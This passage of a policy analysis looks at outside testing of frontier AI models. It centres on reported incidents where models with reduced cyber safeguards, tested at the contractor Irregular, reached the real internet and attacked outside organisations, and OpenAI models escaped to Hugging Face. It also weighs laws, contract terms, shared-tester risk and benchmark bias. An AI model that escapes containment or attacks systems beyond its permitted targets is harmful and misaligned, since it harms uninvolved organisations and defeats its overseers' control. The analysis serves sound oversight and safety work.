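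The directorate also uses "harness" more broadly than AI researchers generally do, to include monitoring, workflows and supporting infrastructure. By that definition, Irregular's network and Anthropic's command for ending a run were parts of a single harness, and the leader who authorised the test should have known who was responsible for each part. The directorate's guidance is mainly for such leaders, for example chief information security officers. A developer that has outsourced a test could still assume the guidance is meant for its contractor, and the contractor could assume the client's leaders had authorised the risk.

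Earlier guidance for outside testers mostly dealt with problems other than the harm a model could do to uninvolved people during a test. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from an international network of government evaluators, helps third-party testers decide what to measure and design a repeatable test. It was published on 24 July, and Anthropic had found its first three incidents by that day. RUSI, a British defence think tank, calls in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* for a shared system for giving outsiders secure access to models, to prevent theft, manipulation and misuse by adversaries. A tester could measure accurately and keep a developer's model secret while that model attacked an unrelated website.

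Irregular promised a white paper, which could be more useful to other testers than any of these documents because the firm knows exactly how its isolation failed. It does not appear to have published the paper by early December, and OpenAI does not appear to have published the results of its promised review of third-party testing. The plans in Irregular's August report are too brief for other testers to adopt as a procedure. The UK institute had already published its own changes by 1 October.

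### Laws that require testing or audits

Most laws and bills on outside testing require developers to have their models tested or their practices audited, but cover possible harm from the testing itself in much less detail.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. It binds the companies that sign it, which include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Meta declined to sign. Signatories must have both their own staff and qualified independent evaluators test a model. They can skip the independent testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

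The code also requires that evaluators have appropriate access, staff and time, and expects them to protect confidential information. These conditions should improve the results and protect the developer's secrets, but none of them would have led anyone to check whether Irregular's machines could load a public web page. A developer could have met the requirement by hiring Irregular, so the provision might even have led to more tests being run in the faulty environment.

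The code's separate rules on serious incidents set a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. One small company's deleted account probably would not count, because the AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by grave consequences such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. Even if the deadline had applied, the five days would have started only after a developer learned of the incident.

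California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to explain publicly how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it does not require them to check those third parties' networks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A critical incident generally has to involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised, so the break-ins at Irregular probably did not qualify.

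Illinois SB 315 relies on independent audits of large developers. An audit may be better than an evaluation at finding a fault like Irregular's, because an auditor examines how a company works and could ask for proof that its test machines are isolated. But an auditor who checks a developer against its own safety policies has no obvious reason to visit a contractor unless those policies cover contractors' machines. Before July 2026, Anthropic had overlooked third-party evaluations in its security programme, and an auditor working from the same documents could have overlooked them too.

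In 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in California, under which the state would approve private bodies to certify that developers had reduced certain risks. In the bill's original form, certification also gave developers some protection against lawsuits over harm. The state could make safe testing a condition of approval, and a certifier could make it a condition of certification. If neither did so, the original bill might have left an organisation affected by testing worse off, because a certified developer would have had a new defence against a claim about a network the certifier had never examined.

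Of the two, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 comes closer to regulating testers. It would require AI auditors to enrol with the state before working in California, and would let people report auditors' misconduct. It mainly covers auditors' honesty and independence, so an enrolled firm could meet its standard and still leave a machine connected. Irregular also might not count as an auditor, because it measures what models can do and does not certify that a developer has followed any rule.

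The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. This might have hastened the warnings in July 2026, but no reporting rule would have helped during the six months when nobody knew about the incident.

A short law could address the defect directly by forbidding a developer to supply a model with reduced cyber safeguards until someone independent of the team that built the test environment had verified the environment's network access. It would make sense to bind the developer, since it controls the model and its contractor may be abroad. Anthropic already requires its partners to verify their settings before every evaluation, so the law would mainly add the independent check and a penalty for skipping it.

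### Contract terms for a shared test environment

A contract can bind a particular tester sooner than a new law can. In May, two months before the break-ins came to light, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. In its report on the workshop, NIST identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and each supplier's responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

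An October commentary in SC Media proposes three contract terms for outside testing. Its main criticism is that testing contracts cover one client's job, while the same equipment may serve many clients. A typical contract requires the tester to notify a client if that client's data leaks or its test goes wrong, but may not require notice if the tester discovers the same fault during a competitor's test.

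He first wants a dated record of every run. It would identify the environment version, the network access in effect, the permitted targets, the model and its safeguards, and where the tester stored the evidence. It would also state whether the client had shared the equipment with others.

Whether this record would have helped in July depends on how Irregular would have produced it. If software had copied the planned settings into the record, thousands of entries would have wrongly listed the machine as isolated. A program that tried to reach a public address at the start of each run and recorded the result would have shown on the first run that the machine could reach the internet, contrary to what both companies believed. An automatic rule could then have cancelled the run. The author presents the record mainly as a way to investigate old tests, but a record based on such connection checks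 could have prevented the break-ins altogether.

A list of every run that had a working connection would also have helped Anthropic's first search, which missed a set of connected runs. With that list, Anthropic could have found the January incident in July, and the victim would have heard about it some weeks sooner.

The second term requires the tester to tell a client about any significant fault it finds in an environment used for that client's runs, no matter whose test exposed it. The notice should list the affected runs and dates, the control that failed, any traffic to outside networks, and the evidence the tester has not yet examined.

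Irregular did roughly this within days of hearing from Anthropic, though it had no known obligation to. A clause requiring this would therefore have saved OpenAI, Meta and Google little time. It would mainly have helped clients whose models had used the connected machines without attacking anyone, by giving them a right to know that their tests had been unsafe and that their results came from a different environment from the one they had ordered. It is unclear whether Irregular told any such clients.

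The clause has a gap because it binds only the tester, and in July a client found the fault. If the client had also been required to give warning within 24 hours, Anthropic would have warned Irregular on Saturday instead of Monday, and Irregular could have stopped any tests planned for the weekend.

The third term gives each client the right to have its past runs checked for a faulty configuration. At Irregular, this would have covered at least January to July. OpenAI could have obtained a list of its runs that had been online and read those transcripts itself instead of relying on Irregular's investigation. This right would also make it harder for a tester to report only the cases its own staff considered serious.

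Such a right is of little use if the records no longer exist. This can happen because logs expire, because someone changes a setting without recording which jobs used it, or because different teams run the tests and maintain the equipment. If Irregular had kept its logs for only 90 days, then when Anthropic's warning arrived it would have had none from before 28 April. The records would have covered Google's break-ins in May but not the January incident. A contract therefore needs a minimum retention period, and a year would have been enough for every incident known so far. It should also specify what happens if the tester cannot answer. The client could be entitled to assume that all its runs in the period were exposed and to have the tester pay for the search.

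The commentary hardly discusses costs. Storage would be cheap. If, for illustration, each transcript took up 10 megabytes, a job of 5,000 runs would fill 50 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory stick. Staff time matters more to a company of about 50 people that returns results within three days. Employees have to build and maintain the recording system and answer each client's questions, probably while also dealing with an emergency.

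Keeping transcripts of a break-in for a year prolongs the danger of a leak, because they can contain the victim's passwords, email addresses and chat histories. The Epstein Becker Green lawyers advise companies to work out how to reconcile preserving evidence with privacy duties and deletion schedules before an incident happens. Detailed records can also help someone suing the company that keeps them, so both the tester and its client have a reason to prefer vague ones.

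Notices about shared equipment also create a confidentiality problem, though a manageable one. A notice reveals that something went wrong in another client's test, and with so few clients the recipient may guess whose it was. The author wants clients to learn only about their own runs. He would also limit notices to significant faults in equipment the client had used, which should stop a tester from burying an important warning among trivial ones.

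These terms would give no rights to the organisations that models attack. A contract could require the tester to notify those organisations within a fixed time, whether or not its clients were ready to make an announcement. The affected organisations generally could not enforce this unless the contract gave them the right to, but a developer could. The tester could also no longer cite client confidentiality as a reason to wait.

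### How financial regulation handles outside suppliers

Banks have relied on outside technology companies for decades, and their regulators have had time to work out who is responsible when a supplier fails. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect in January 2025, covers banks, insurers and most other financial firms. Under Article 28, a firm that outsources a technology service remains fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations, even when the supplier is at fault.

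The firm also has to investigate a supplier before signing, keep a register of its technology contracts, secure the right to inspect suppliers of important services, and plan how it would leave the supplier. Article 29 also requires the firm to assess concentration before outsourcing an important function, by considering whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already depends on it for other things. The firm must then weigh the alternatives, but it may still choose the concentrated option.

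DORA has rules for tests that resemble Irregular's. Major financial firms must regularly hire specialists to attack their live systems as a criminal would. Outside testers need proven expertise and a good reputation, must hold accreditation or follow a formal code of conduct, and must provide independent assurance that they manage the risks of the test. They also need insurance that covers their misconduct and negligence. None of the AI evaluation laws described above regulates testers' safety practices as strictly.

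| Duty in EU financial regulation | Equivalent for an AI developer | How well it would transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Full responsibility for outsourced services | Answer for containment in a contractor's tests | Well; it requires no extra testers |
| A register of contracts, available to the regulator | Report which firms test which models | Well, if an agency keeps the lists confidential |
| Rights to inspect the supplier | Check the contractor's test machines | Fairly well, if other clients' secrets stay protected |
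| An assessment of concentration | Consider whether the tester is replaceable | Partly; the answer will often be no |
| A plan for leaving the supplier | Have another tester or an internal team ready | Poorly, while qualified testers are scarce |
| Accredited and insured attack testers | Accredited and insured AI testers | Partly; the standards and insurance are immature |

Full responsibility would have had the most direct effect on Anthropic. In July, Anthropic assumed sole responsibility for repairs. A rule like Article 28 would have required it to take that responsibility before the tests. Anthropic would have needed its own evidence that the machines were offline, because Irregular's assurance would not have satisfied a regulator. Such a rule still relies on the developer to perform the check, and it gives the developer a credible reason to do so only if a regulator has the power to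 fine.

Inspection is harder when one small firm serves several competitors. If four developers each sent a team to Irregular, the visits would take up staff time and might expose one client's models to another. European rules allow financial firms to pool their audits of a shared supplier. Irregular's clients could likewise hire a security company to check the network for all of them and report on the machines without describing the models.

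A confidential register of the testing contractors each AI developer uses would also be cheap. In July, apparently only Irregular knew which developers had used the same environments. Financial regulators collect firms' registers of suppliers and can see when many firms use the same one. An agency with similar lists from AI developers could have contacted Irregular's other clients on the day Anthropic reported its incidents, without waiting for Irregular to search its logs.

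Article 29 would have helped less. It concerns one firm's dependence on a supplier, so Anthropic would have asked whether it could replace Irregular, not how many competitors also used it. DORA handles sector-wide dependence separately, by letting European authorities designate critical technology suppliers and oversee them directly. They designated 19 in November 2025, including large cloud companies. Irregular, a firm of 50 people, would be a strange addition on size alone, but there is a case for supervising it if most leading developers send it their most dangerous models.

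The comparison with banks is weakest when it comes to leaving a supplier. A bank can move its data to another cloud company, slowly and at some expense. A developer that leaves Irregular has only a handful of other capable testers to choose from, and some may be busy or unwilling to work for it. It could run the tests itself, as many banks could do with their software, but it would lose the independence it was paying for. The EU code of practice accounts for this scarcity by excusing developers that search for an outside tester and find none.

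The two kinds of risk also fall on different people. If a bank's supplier fails, the bank's own customers notice and complain, and regulators wrote DORA largely to keep services running for them. Irregular's mistake hurt outsiders without interrupting anything for Anthropic or its customers. A financial rule copied without changes would therefore protect the developer's operations but not those outsiders. A version for AI testing would need an explicit duty to outsiders, with prompt notice to any organisation that a model reaches.

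Accreditation has begun to develop. CREST, a non-profit that accredits security testing companies, launched a standard for testing systems built on generative AI. Professional Security quotes its chief executive, Nick Benson, as saying that offering such tests and delivering them effectively are "two different things". The standard covers the related skill of finding weaknesses in a client's AI product, but not the skills needed to keep a model with hacking tools and no safeguards inside a simulated network. An accreditation body could add those skills.

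Requiring audits and insurance could drive small testers out of the market if they had to pay for both themselves. Insurers have little data on how often a tested model attacks someone, so they may charge high premiums or refuse coverage. The developer could instead pay for the audit and insurance as part of the price of a test. It can afford them more easily than its contractor can, and paying would give it a reason to ask what the insurer and auditor had found.

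## How sharing a tester makes failures coincide

A developer that outsources a test may suffer from its tester's mistakes, and developers that share a tester may suffer from the same mistake at the same time. When OpenAI's models escaped to Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI ran itself, no other company's models were involved. The open connection at Irregular involved models from four companies, and OpenAI wrote that Irregular had told it about incidents at other labs "from the same testing environment".

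### A simple model of shared risk

Suppose four developers each have a 5% chance per year of sending a model to a test environment with a dangerous defect. The 5% is illustrative, because nobody has published real rates.

If each of the four developers hires a different tester, and the testers make mistakes independently, each environment has a separate 5% chance of being defective. The chance that all four are sound is then 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, which leaves an 18.5% chance that at least one is defective. The chance that all four are defective is 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million.

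If all four developers use a single environment at a single tester, either nobody has a defect or everybody does.

| | Four independent testers | One shared tester |
|---|---|---|
| At least one developer has a defective environment | 18.5% | 5% |
| All four have one | About 0.0006% | 5% |
| Expected number of developers with one | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The expected number is the average over many years, and it is the same in both columns because each developer's own risk is still 5%. When developers share a tester, failures occur in fewer years but affect more developers at once.

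This trade-off is bad only if four failures together do more harm than four separate ones, which is not obvious for break-ins. An organisation attacked by Claude is no worse off because Gemini attacked somebody else in the same month. A small tester may struggle to help several clients investigate at once, but a shared defect is easier to deal with once someone finds it. After Anthropic found the defect, Irregular knew where to look in its other clients' tests, whereas four unrelated defects would have had to be found separately.

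### Common-cause failure

Real arrangements usually fall between the two columns. Developers with different testers may still depend on the same software, or on testers whose staff learned the same habits. Reliability engineers have long faced this problem in nuclear plants, where a backup pump helps little if one flood can stop both pumps. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines common-cause failures as multiple failures of components from shared root causes.

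*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022), a paper on software in digital control systems, adds that there must be a coupling mechanism, which is whatever connects the cause to several components. At Irregular, the cause was the open connection, and the coupling mechanism was the use of the same environment for several clients. A remedy can therefore aim either to remove the cause or to stop it from reaching every client.

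The simplest way to put numbers on this is the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the fraction of each component's risk that comes from a shared source. If p is the total risk to one developer, then βp is the shared part and (1 − β)p is the developer's own part. The chance that all n developers fail together is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

If a fifth of each developer's 5% risk is shared, the shared part is 1% and the developer's own part is 4%. The chance that all four fail together is then just over 1%, about 1,600 times the chance with independent testers. The chance that at least one fails is about 16%.

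The model also gives a developer's risk of having a defect after a competitor reports one. That risk stays at 5% if their testers are fully independent, but rises to about 23% if a fifth of the risk is shared. On this reasoning, Anthropic's decision to search its transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure was sensible, even though the Hugging Face break-in had involved neither Irregular nor an open connection.

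The one-fifth is a guess. Engineers in other industries estimate beta with checklists about a system's design and operation, but nobody appears to have published such an estimate for AI testers. But the conclusion does not depend much on the exact value. If only a twentieth of the risk were shared, four failures together would still be about 400 times as likely as if the failures were independent.

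The beta factor model assumes, less realistically, that a common cause always affects every component in the group, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a software manual for reliability engineers, explains. At Irregular, the open connection exposed every client whose tests ran on the connected machines, but AI models attacked outsiders in only a small fraction of runs, so a client could have been exposed without a break-in occurring in its tests.

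### How the number of runs matters

Irregular puts the incident rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but a typical job involves thousands of simulations. If each simulation had an independent chance of exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one incident in 5,000 simulations would be 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. If four clients each ordered 5,000 simulations, the chance that at least one client had an incident would be about 86%.

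These are upper estimates, because Irregular says "fewer than". In July, Anthropic found incidents in six of 141,006 runs. At that rate, the chance of at least one incident in 5,000 runs would be about 19%.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Four of Anthropic's six runs attacked the same organisation in the same scenario, so including that scenario made a job far more dangerous. If incidents always came in groups of four, a group would occur about once in 40,000 runs, and the chance of any incident in a job of 5,000 runs would fall from 39% to about 12%. Fewer jobs would have break-ins, but each of those would have several.

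Sharing an environment makes a defect more likely to cause harm, since more runs pass through it. In principle, the defect is also more likely to be found, because four clients reading their own transcripts have more chances to notice it than one does. At Irregular, this helped little, perhaps because each company assumed that someone else had checked the connection.

### Wrong results that several developers share

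A tester can also mislead several developers without any model escaping the test environment. A broken task makes every model that attempts it look weaker than it is, and scoring that accepts a shortcut makes every model that finds the shortcut look stronger. Comparing the models' scores may not reveal such an error, because it can shift them all in the same direction.

In the Anthropic incident where the target machine shut down after 24 hours, for example, a score would have been a poor measure of the model's ability. If the same time limit applied to other clients, every developer's slower models would have seemed less capable than they were.

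The open internet connection may also have distorted test results. A model could have used it to find a helpful tool, or spent hours attacking a real website instead of the simulated target. Irregular, Anthropic and OpenAI mention no corrected scores in their published accounts of the break-ins from July and August.

Such an error could affect a release. In its 2025 assessment of o3 and o4-mini, Irregular based its reassuring verdict partly on the models' failure to solve its hard challenges, and OpenAI cited that verdict in the system card. If a fault in the environment had made those challenges impossible to solve, Irregular could have reached the same verdict about a more dangerous model.

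For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card, published in April 2026, Irregular tested the model on two sets of challenges, one for individual hacking skills and one, called CyScenarioBench, for long, multi-stage attacks. GPT-5.5 solved all the individual-skill challenges, including three that GPT-5.4 had failed. On CyScenarioBench, it solved 7 of 11 challenges with an average success rate of 26%, compared with 5 and 9% for GPT-5.4. Irregular concluded that the model would significantly help a novice or moderately skilled attacker, but that limits such as poor operational security would make its skills harder to use in real attacks.

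OpenAI classed GPT-5.5's cyber capability as High but not Critical. Critical is its level for models that can carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets from start to finish. The reasons it gave for ruling out Critical came from its own tests. In one, GPT-5.5 spent days looking for weaknesses in widely used software but never produced a complete working attack. The British and American government institutes had also tested the model. A mistake by Irregular would therefore probably not have changed the classification by itself, though it could have made a wrong classification look better supported.

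### How many developers use the same tests

Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also included results from nine of the CyScenarioBench challenges. Opus 5 completed 33.7%, compared with 24.4% for Opus 4.8 and 47.0% for Mythos 5. Partly on this evidence, Anthropic judged that Opus 5's cyber capabilities fell between those of the other two models and chose safeguards similar to those on Claude Fable 5.

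By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had shared Irregular as a tester for more than a year. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) describes a joint evaluation with Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, and Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* gives the success rates from that work. Irregular also assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 and wrote that it was smarter than its predecessors but still not a dependable offensive tool.

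| Date | Models | What Irregular contributed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini | An assessment | No significant risk as a tool for cyberattack |
| July 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 48 challenges | 65% and 52% success |
| August 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 | An assessment | Not a dependable offensive tool |
| April 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Two sets of challenges | 7 of 11 long challenges solved |
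| July 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | The CyScenarioBench benchmark | 33.7% of nine challenges completed |

Irregular's *A Frontier Fortnight* adds Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to the models the company had evaluated by late 2025. It says that Irregular's methods had become the standard and that Anthropic used the company's scoring framework, SOLVE, for Claude Opus 4.5. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) provides some outside confirmation, listing 23 private challenges developed with Irregular among Anthropic's cyber tests.

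This is good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on Irregular, but it does not show the firm's market share. Irregular has an interest in presenting itself as the industry standard, and no independent count of its work appears to be available. Both developers also used other evidence, and Anthropic says it ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations in-house.

Looking only at contractors understates how much the developers share. UK AISI tested both GPT-5.5 and Opus 5. OpenAI and Anthropic both use ExploitGym, a public benchmark of 869 real software vulnerabilities that university researchers built with staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. When Anthropic ran it, the model under test judged whether its own successful attacks had used the intended vulnerability. If several developers scored it this way, their results could share a bias even if they had not hired the same tester.

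Neither the GPT-5.5 and Opus 5 system cards nor the companies' accounts of the break-ins report a case in which an error by Irregular gave several developers the same wrong verdict. This is only mildly reassuring, because a wrong score may look normal until another tester measures the same ability, unlike a break-in, which leaves evidence on somebody's server.

Anthropic writes that CyScenarioBench tests whether models can plan and carry out multi-stage cyber operations under realistic constraints. Irregular uses almost the same words to describe the set of evaluations in which the break-ins occurred. The two may be the same or closely related, though neither company has confirmed this. If they are the same, some of the published scores could come from machines that were connected to the internet by mistake.

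### The case for sharing a tester

A shared tester can give different developers' models the same tasks and score them the same way. This makes it easier for governments and customers to compare the models' risks, and harder for a developer to choose whichever test makes its model look safest.

The published results are less comparable than they look. OpenAI reported a 26% score for GPT-5.5 on 11 CyScenarioBench challenges, while Anthropic reported 33.7% for Opus 5 on nine. If the two extra challenges were among those GPT-5.5 never solved, its average on Anthropic's nine would be about 32%, and the gap would almost disappear. The companies may also have used different tools and budgets. A shared tester makes a fair comparison possible, but the developers still have to agree to the same test and publish the same figures.

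Sharing a tester also pools expertise. Very few firms can test leading models well, and spreading the work across less capable ones could raise each developer's risk. Suppose one specialist serves four developers and has a 2% chance of a defect that affects them all, while four less experienced firms serve one developer each and have a 5% chance each. The expected number of developers with a defective environment is 0.08 with the specialist and 0.2 with the other firms. All four developers are still much more likely to fail together with the specialist, but most people would probably accept that to have less than half as many failures on average.

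It is unclear whether Irregular's specialism made its environments safer. A competent tester can still have a shared configuration defect, as the commentary in SC Media points out. Designing a realistic attack and keeping a network sealed are different skills, and the speed and volume of work for many clients can make mistakes more likely.

The best argument for sharing a tester is that one repair protects every client. Irregular could disable the affected evaluation for all of its clients at once. If four testers had separately made similar mistakes, each mistake would have needed its own repair, and a tester might not have heard about the others' problems. But someone has to find the defect first, and until then sharing a tester exposes every client to it.

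### Why different testers may make the same mistakes

Hiring several testers protects developers from a shared mistake only if the testers tend to make different mistakes. Software engineers hoped for similar protection from N-version programming, in which separate people write versions of the same program, and a computer runs them all and accepts the majority's answer. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both should fail on only one input in a million.

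Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested this assumption. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other.

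Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all the programs. The researchers then ran every program on one million random cases and compared its answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 of the million cases. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened in about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together in two cases.

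About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Going to different universities did not help much. In a preliminary analysis, the researchers found that all the shared faults involved programs from both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is wrong in borderline cases when a computer works with limited precision. Others checked for only one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as other students.

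Knight and Leveson had studied one fairly small program, and they concluded only that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted. Supporters of the method still criticised them, and they responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, later supported their main point in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that experiments could not justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs.

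AI systems show the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) asked coding agents built on 23 models to write programs to the original specification in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the screening. In a million cases, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was to use the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. It appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

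Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 when Ron and colleagues tested every possible group of three programs. However, more than half of the original average came from a single program that failed 10,469 times, which the other two programs in its group easily outvoted. Voting did much less to prevent failures from shared mistakes. The worst groups still failed 419 times, presumably because at least two of their three programs had the same fault.

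Similarly, a second tester will probably catch a mistake that only the first tester makes, but is less likely to catch one that is common in the field. AI testers may be less independent than Knight and Leveson's students, who were told not to talk to each other. UK AISI and Irregular, for example, have published research together. The comparison is loose because designing a safety test is not much like writing a small program with one correct answer, but it is a good reason not to trust the result of multiplying two testers' error rates together.

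### Comparing the remedies

Adding a second tester reduces the risk from wrong verdicts but increases the risk of a break-in. A wrong verdict is most dangerous when both testers get it wrong. If each has a 5% chance of error and a fifth of that risk is shared, the chance that both are wrong is about 1.2%. This is nearly five times what it would be if their errors were independent, but still well below the 5% risk with one tester. But a break-in requires only one defective environment, and if both testers run the hacking tests, the chance that at least one environment is defective rises from 5% to nearly 9%.

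Two testers can also disagree, which is useful but leaves the developer to find out why. Opus 5 scored well below Mythos 5 on CyScenarioBench, but UK AISI judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, poorly defended networks. The institute had tested an earlier version of Opus 5 on different tasks, so both results could be correct. With only the CyScenarioBench result, Anthropic might have been overconfident about the gap.

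A tester could also build a separate environment for each client. This would make the clients' failures less likely to coincide, particularly if the tester used different fictional names and network settings for each. But the same engineers would probably reuse the same templates, so the clients would still share some of the risk. The tester would also have more environments to maintain, and the clients' results would be harder to compare. Separate environments also would not stop agents with internet access from sharing logins on public websites, as happened in UK AISI's test.

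The third remedy is an independent check of containment, in which someone outside the team that built the environment tries to reach the internet from the test machines before any model runs. The table compares the remedies for four developers, again with a 5% risk of a defect in each environment. It assumes that half the risk is still shared when one tester builds separate environments, that a fifth is shared between two testers, and that the independent check catches 90% of defects. All these figures are illustrative.

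| Arrangement | At least one developer exposed to a defect | All four exposed | Expected number exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared environment | 5% | 5% | 0.2 |
| Separate environments at one tester | 11.9% | 2.5% | 0.2 |
| All four developers use the same two testers | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.35 |
| One shared environment with an independent check | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.02 |

The check works best because it removes defects, whereas separate environments only change which developers have them at the same time. It also costs less when developers share a tester, since one check can cover all of them, while four separate testers would each need their own.

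The 90% figure assumes that the checker tests the machines themselves instead of relying on documents that describe them as offline. Even a good check can miss an unknown flaw like the one OpenAI's models exploited. That is a reason to have the model look for ways out too, as Anthropic now asks.

Checking the network doesn't catch a broken task or a bad scoring method, so a developer still needs a second opinion on the results, though perhaps not for every test. If every available measurement puts a model far from a threshold, a moderate error by one tester is unlikely to change the decision. A second tester is most useful when the model is close to the threshold or when the release depends heavily on a single contractor's result. To limit the extra risk of a break-in, the second tester could start by reviewing the first tester's tasks, scoring and transcripts, then rerun only the tests whose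 results are in doubt.
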